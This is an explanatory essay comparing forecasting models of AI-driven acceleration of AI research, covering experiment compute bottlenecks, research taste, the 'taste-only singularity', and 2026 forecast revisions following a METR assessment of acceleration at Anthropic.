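Davidson and Houlden also used interviews. Forethought interviewed five researchers, who on average expected overall progress to become about 5 times as fast, which implies a 10-fold speed-up for software alone. When asked about each source of improvement separately, they gave answers that implied a 28-fold speed-up. In interviews for AI 2027, researchers thought that having a tenth of the compute would make them 40% slower, from which Davidson and Houlden derived a 21-fold speed-up. They chose a cautious range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found the easiest improvements.

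This range determines most of the result. If progress kept its initial pace, three years of progress would fit into one year with a speed-up of at least 6, and ten years would fit with a speed-up of at least 20. Davidson and Houlden treat each doubling between 2 and 32 as equally likely, so the chances are 60% and 17%. The full simulation gives 57% and 18%. Its feedback loop changes these figures little because runs in which progress accelerates roughly balance runs in which it slows down.

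The forecast therefore depends heavily on the weight given to compute. OpenAI's spending suggests raising that weight from one half to two thirds. If this lowered the whole range in proportion, the same steady-pace calculation would give a 28% chance of three years' progress in one year and no chance of ten years' progress. Acceleration after the jump could still raise both probabilities.

Experiments enter the model a second time through r. Davidson and Houlden start from Eth and Davidson's estimate of 1.4 and raise it to 4 for similar reasons. They then lower it to 3 because the number of experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because the scale of the hardware is fixed, and finally to 1.2 to allow for improvements that people and AI will have made before full automation.

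The model's plausible range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2, which gives a 58% chance that r is above 1 and progress accelerates at first. Without two reductions made to account for fixed compute, the central value would be 2.8 and the chance about 97%. The first reduction is a judgement, and the second comes from comparing two measurements of progress in image recognition. Efficiency doubled every 16 months in OpenAI's analysis, which held the level of capability fixed, but every 9 months in Epoch AI's, which did not.

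Allowing for retraining hardly changes the results, because Davidson and Houlden assume that companies can keep shortening their training runs. They also keep σ at exactly 1, so the gains from extra labour never reach a ceiling. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its exact numbers.

### From coding labour to research effort

The AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. Unlike Davidson and Houlden's simulation, it treats research taste as a separate skill. In the model, coding labour lets a company run experiments faster, and taste makes each experiment more valuable.

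The first step combines the coding done by people and by AI. Because programmers get in one another's way, the model takes roughly the square root of the total, so a hundredfold increase in coding labour counts as tenfold. Experimental compute also has diminishing returns, and the model raises it to the power 0.65. A CES function then combines the two adjusted inputs, L for labour and C for compute, into experiment throughput, X:

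X = [w × C^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In the model, w is the weight on compute and ρ sets how easily coding labour can substitute for compute. The median value of ρ is −0.155, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.87, so throughput has a ceiling however much coding labour a company has. The forecasters are very unsure how high this ceiling is. Their 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is 2 to 201 times.

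The next table uses a ceiling of 20, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. This corresponds to a weight on compute of 0.63, close to compute's share of OpenAI's research spending.

| Change from today | Experiment throughput |
|---|---|
| 10 times the coding labour | 1.5 times |
| 100 times the coding labour | 2.1 times |
| 10,000 times the coding labour | 3.9 times |
| Unlimited coding labour | 20 times |
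| 10 times the experimental compute | 2.5 times |

A tenfold increase in chips raises research throughput more than a hundredfold increase in coding labour. Large differences in the ceiling produce much smaller differences in throughput. A hundredfold increase in coding labour raises throughput 1.2-fold with a ceiling of 2 and 3.3-fold with a ceiling of 201.

Taste, T, has no such limit on its effect, because the model multiplies throughput by it to get research effort:

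R = T × X

In the December version, the best researchers have 3.7 times the taste of the median one. If AI raised a company's taste from the median researcher's level to the best researcher's, research effort would rise 3.7-fold on the same chips, almost as much as it would with 10,000 times the coding labour. A company's taste is the average over its researchers, with AI replacing everyone it surpasses. This average therefore rises slowly while AI replaces the weakest researchers, and faster once it has surpassed most of them.

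Research effort then enters the growth law, with λ set to 1 and β equal to 1 − φ. A higher β means that improvements get harder to find more quickly. Multiplying efficiency by training compute gives effective compute, which determines how good the next AI is at coding and how much taste it has, and the loop repeats. Unlike Davidson and Houlden's simulation, this one lets the stock of chips grow, so progress can continue even if the feedback loop is weak.

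Thomas Kwa of METR, who studied the model closely, doubted parts of this structure. He suspected that averaging understates the influence of the best researchers, because they set a company's direction. He also pointed out that the estimates behind the throughput formula concern people with ten times the compute or unlimited coding help, whereas a superhuman AI researcher might learn to run experiments with less compute. If so, the formula would overstate the bottleneck.

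### The taste-only singularity

Chips accumulate slowly, and once AI does all the coding, more coding labour adds little. The fastest takeoffs in the model therefore depend on taste. The forecasters call the process a taste-only singularity if improvements in taste alone can make progress accelerate.

If throughput is constant and AI's taste doubles m times whenever effective compute doubles, each doubling of efficiency multiplies research effort by 2^m through better taste. It also makes further improvements 2^β times as hard to find, so the growth rate of efficiency rises if m is larger than β.

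The forecasters express the result as the time taken by one doubling of AI's contribution to research, compared with the doubling before. Doubling taste takes 1/m doublings of effective compute, so the ratio is:

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

The December median values are 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, which makes b about 1.2. Each doubling therefore takes about 20% longer than the last, so taste alone would not sustain an explosion. To reach the threshold, AI's taste would have to improve 27% faster as effective compute grows.

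Outcomes vary widely around the median. In simulations using the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, successive doublings get shorter 38% of the time. In 17% of simulations, they shorten at least as quickly as in the takeoff model behind AI 2027, where b was about 0.7. If the first doubling took six months, the fourth would take about ten months with b at 1.2 and about two months with b at 0.7.

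The difference between the two models comes mainly from m. For AI 2027, the forecasters estimated r from a guess about how long human researchers would need to get from one level of AI to the next. For the new model, they looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range in various other skills and assumed research taste would behave similarly.

Takeoff in the model can be fast even if research taste improves slowly, because coding and chips also contribute. With Lifland's settings, 26% of simulations go from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and 43% do so in under three years. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of human programmers. A superintelligence is an AI that, at nearly all intellectual tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. Part of this period comes before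 AI can do research without people, so takeoff measured from that point is shorter.

Lifland's own estimates were 30% and 60%. He raised the model's figures partly because AI could speed up chip production, and partly because companies with vast amounts of AI labour could move to research that needs less compute. The model doesn't include this second possibility, which Davidson ranked highest among his arguments against a compute bottleneck.

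Experimental compute also affects when takeoff begins. The earlier model for AI 2027 counted only labour. With median settings, it had a superhuman coder arriving in January 2027, while the December model had one arriving in December 2031. Adding experimental compute accounts for about one year of the five-year difference. A weaker effect of AI on research before full automation accounts for about two years, slower growth in staff and chips for one, and changes to other settings for one. The year added by experimental compute is a delay before takeoff and doesn't measure how much experiments slow takeoff itself.

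### The 2026 revisions

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the expected date of an automated coder about a year and a half earlier. Forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They did so mainly because the length of coding tasks AI could do had grown faster than they had expected, and experiments played no part in the change.

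The August revision of the forecasting model, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), began to simulate the training run of the leading AI model, which lowers the chance of a very fast takeoff. Halstead also allowed for serial delays that nobody has thought of yet. In a randomly chosen quarter of his simulations, the period from automated coder to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything must last at least six months.

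Early results from *TasteVal* had the opposite effect, leading Lifland to raise two settings. One is the slope, which is how fast AI's taste rises as effective compute grows. The other is the ratio of the best researcher's taste to the median researcher's. Because m is proportional to the slope multiplied by the logarithm of this ratio, each forecaster's settings imply an approximate value of m. The table keeps β at its December value and ignores the new training delay.

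| Forecaster | Slope | Best researcher's taste compared with the median | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 times | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 times | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 times | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 times | 11% shorter |

The three forecasters use the same equations, but their estimates of taste fall on different sides of the threshold for a taste-only singularity. The December results of 20% and 38% are out of date because they use a slope of 2.1 and a ratio of 3.7, both of which Lifland has replaced, and a model without training runs. Lifland's new settings make acceleration more likely, while the training delay makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. According to the AI Futures Project, the delay alone slows takeoff somewhat with both Lifland's and Kokotajlo's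 settings.

### A model without taste

Kwa found the AI Futures Model hard to understand, with its 33 parameters, and built one with eight. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, describes it. Kwa doesn't separate taste from coding, because he regards the early stages of taste as continuous with the planning that coding requires. If AI can do a fraction f of research tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and their labour goes 1/(1 − f) times as far. Research output is then:

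R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

L is human labour and C is compute. Kwa assumes that labour's exponent, α, makes up 12% to 35% of the total, so compute has much more weight. AI approaches full automation but never reaches it. In the median simulation, AI does more than 99% of AI research and development by 2032. By 2035, research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times today's level.

Kwa found that the weight on compute has very little effect on the date because both inputs grow quickly in his simulations. The date depends much more on β and on how much more capable AI has to become before it can take over the next part of the work.

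The weight on labour would matter far more if the stock of chips were fixed. If the exponents add up to 0.9, the middle of Kwa's range, automating 99% of the work makes research 1.6 times as fast when labour's share is 12% and 4.3 times as fast when it is 35%. But Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and three years of that growth would raise research output 5- to 10-fold without any further automation. The model's forecasts of rapid progress therefore depend largely on companies continuing to add chips.

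Kwa intended the model to predict when AI will automate research, rather than how fast progress will be afterwards. He notes that superhuman taste could make takeoff faster than his equations allow. The model doesn't include taste as a separate input, so it can't produce a singularity driven by taste alone, and its smooth growth is no evidence against one.

People who forecast without a detailed simulation have been more sceptical. In a 2025 METR pilot study, experts put the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029 at 20%, and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, put it at 8%. Davidson and Houlden's 60% is for a similar acceleration but assumes that AI has already automated AI research. If a threefold acceleration required full automation, and the forecasters accepted the 60%, their answers would imply about a 33% and a 13% chance of full automation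 by 2029. The two groups may therefore have disagreed with Davidson and Houlden mainly about when full automation would happen, rather than how much experiments would slow research afterwards.

### Which numbers are measured

The three recent models differ in which assumption matters most, and little of what they rely on comes from direct measurement.

| Model | Role of experiments | Most influential assumption | Basis |
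|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Fixed compute lowers both the initial speed-up and r | Initial speed-up of 2 to 32 | Interviews, a formula with assumed weights, and judgement |
| AI Futures Model | Compute limits throughput, while taste raises the value of each experiment | How fast AI's taste improves | AI's progress in other skills, adjusted after *TasteVal* |
| METR's simpler model | Compute is a second input that keeps growing | β and the pace of automation | Educated guesses, partly from other models |

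The taste slope has the best chance of being measured, because researchers can now test successive AI models on the same research problems. But *TasteVal* covers problems with fast, reliable scores, and the forecasters need to know how taste will grow once AI surpasses everyone it could learn from. Their forecasting model assumes that the relationship between skill and value stays the same beyond the human range. Under that assumption, an AI whose lead over the median researcher was three times the best researcher's lead would have about 50 times the median researcher's taste. Kwa had no idea whether this was realistic. The forecasters' main check on the shape of the curve was a survey of 12 people, which covered only the human range.

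Other experiment-related settings can also stretch the AI Futures Model's takeoff to more than six and a half years. They include how much a tenfold cut in experimental compute slows research, the ceiling on what coding labour can achieve, and how much taste the first automated coder has. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any one setting. He wanted to revisit serial delays, which the model then left out because it treated compute as the bottleneck.

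### The November 2026 update

The latest revision followed an unexpected result in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports what four researchers found in 11 weeks at the company. Scores on a range of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no sign of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress.

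*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates METR's findings into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the model's probability of an acceleration that large by November 2026 had been below 4%, even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three. The forecasters considered several reasons for the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

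They then kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold figure. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, which can replace all of a company's human researchers, is February 2027. When they also required the acceleration to have been 1.2-fold in May 2026, the date moved later, because such simulations tend to have slower growth. All the forecasters now think this AI will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029, and his colleagues expected it later.

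Because experiments limit how much extra coding labour can speed up research, coding labour alone would have to rise about 22-fold to produce a 1.7-fold acceleration, assuming a ceiling of 20 as in the throughput table. Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that AI made them 12 times as productive, but a 12-fold rise in coding labour would speed up research only 1.5-fold. Better research taste could account for the rest of the acceleration. In the median simulation that fits METR's estimate, AI's research taste had reached that of a median researcher by September 2026.

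Taste may not have contributed this much, because people still direct the research at Anthropic. More experiments could also explain some of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but experimental compute is separate from training compute. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use of AI rose about fivefold in a year. If extra experiments explain more of the acceleration than METR thinks, the filtered simulations overstate how strongly AI is speeding up its own development.

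Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) cites a sceptic of an intelligence explosion who wrote that the report leaves out too much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But whether it compounds depends on the same unmeasured quantities, including how fast research taste improves and how much progress labour can make with fixed compute.

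Other commentators expect slower progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the forecasts. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark results implied. Naam's data show that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in messy daily work. They don't show how fast research is advancing, since an AI that completes only short tasks could still speed up experiments that people plan. They also don't cover Anthropic, which may have accelerated more than its competitors.
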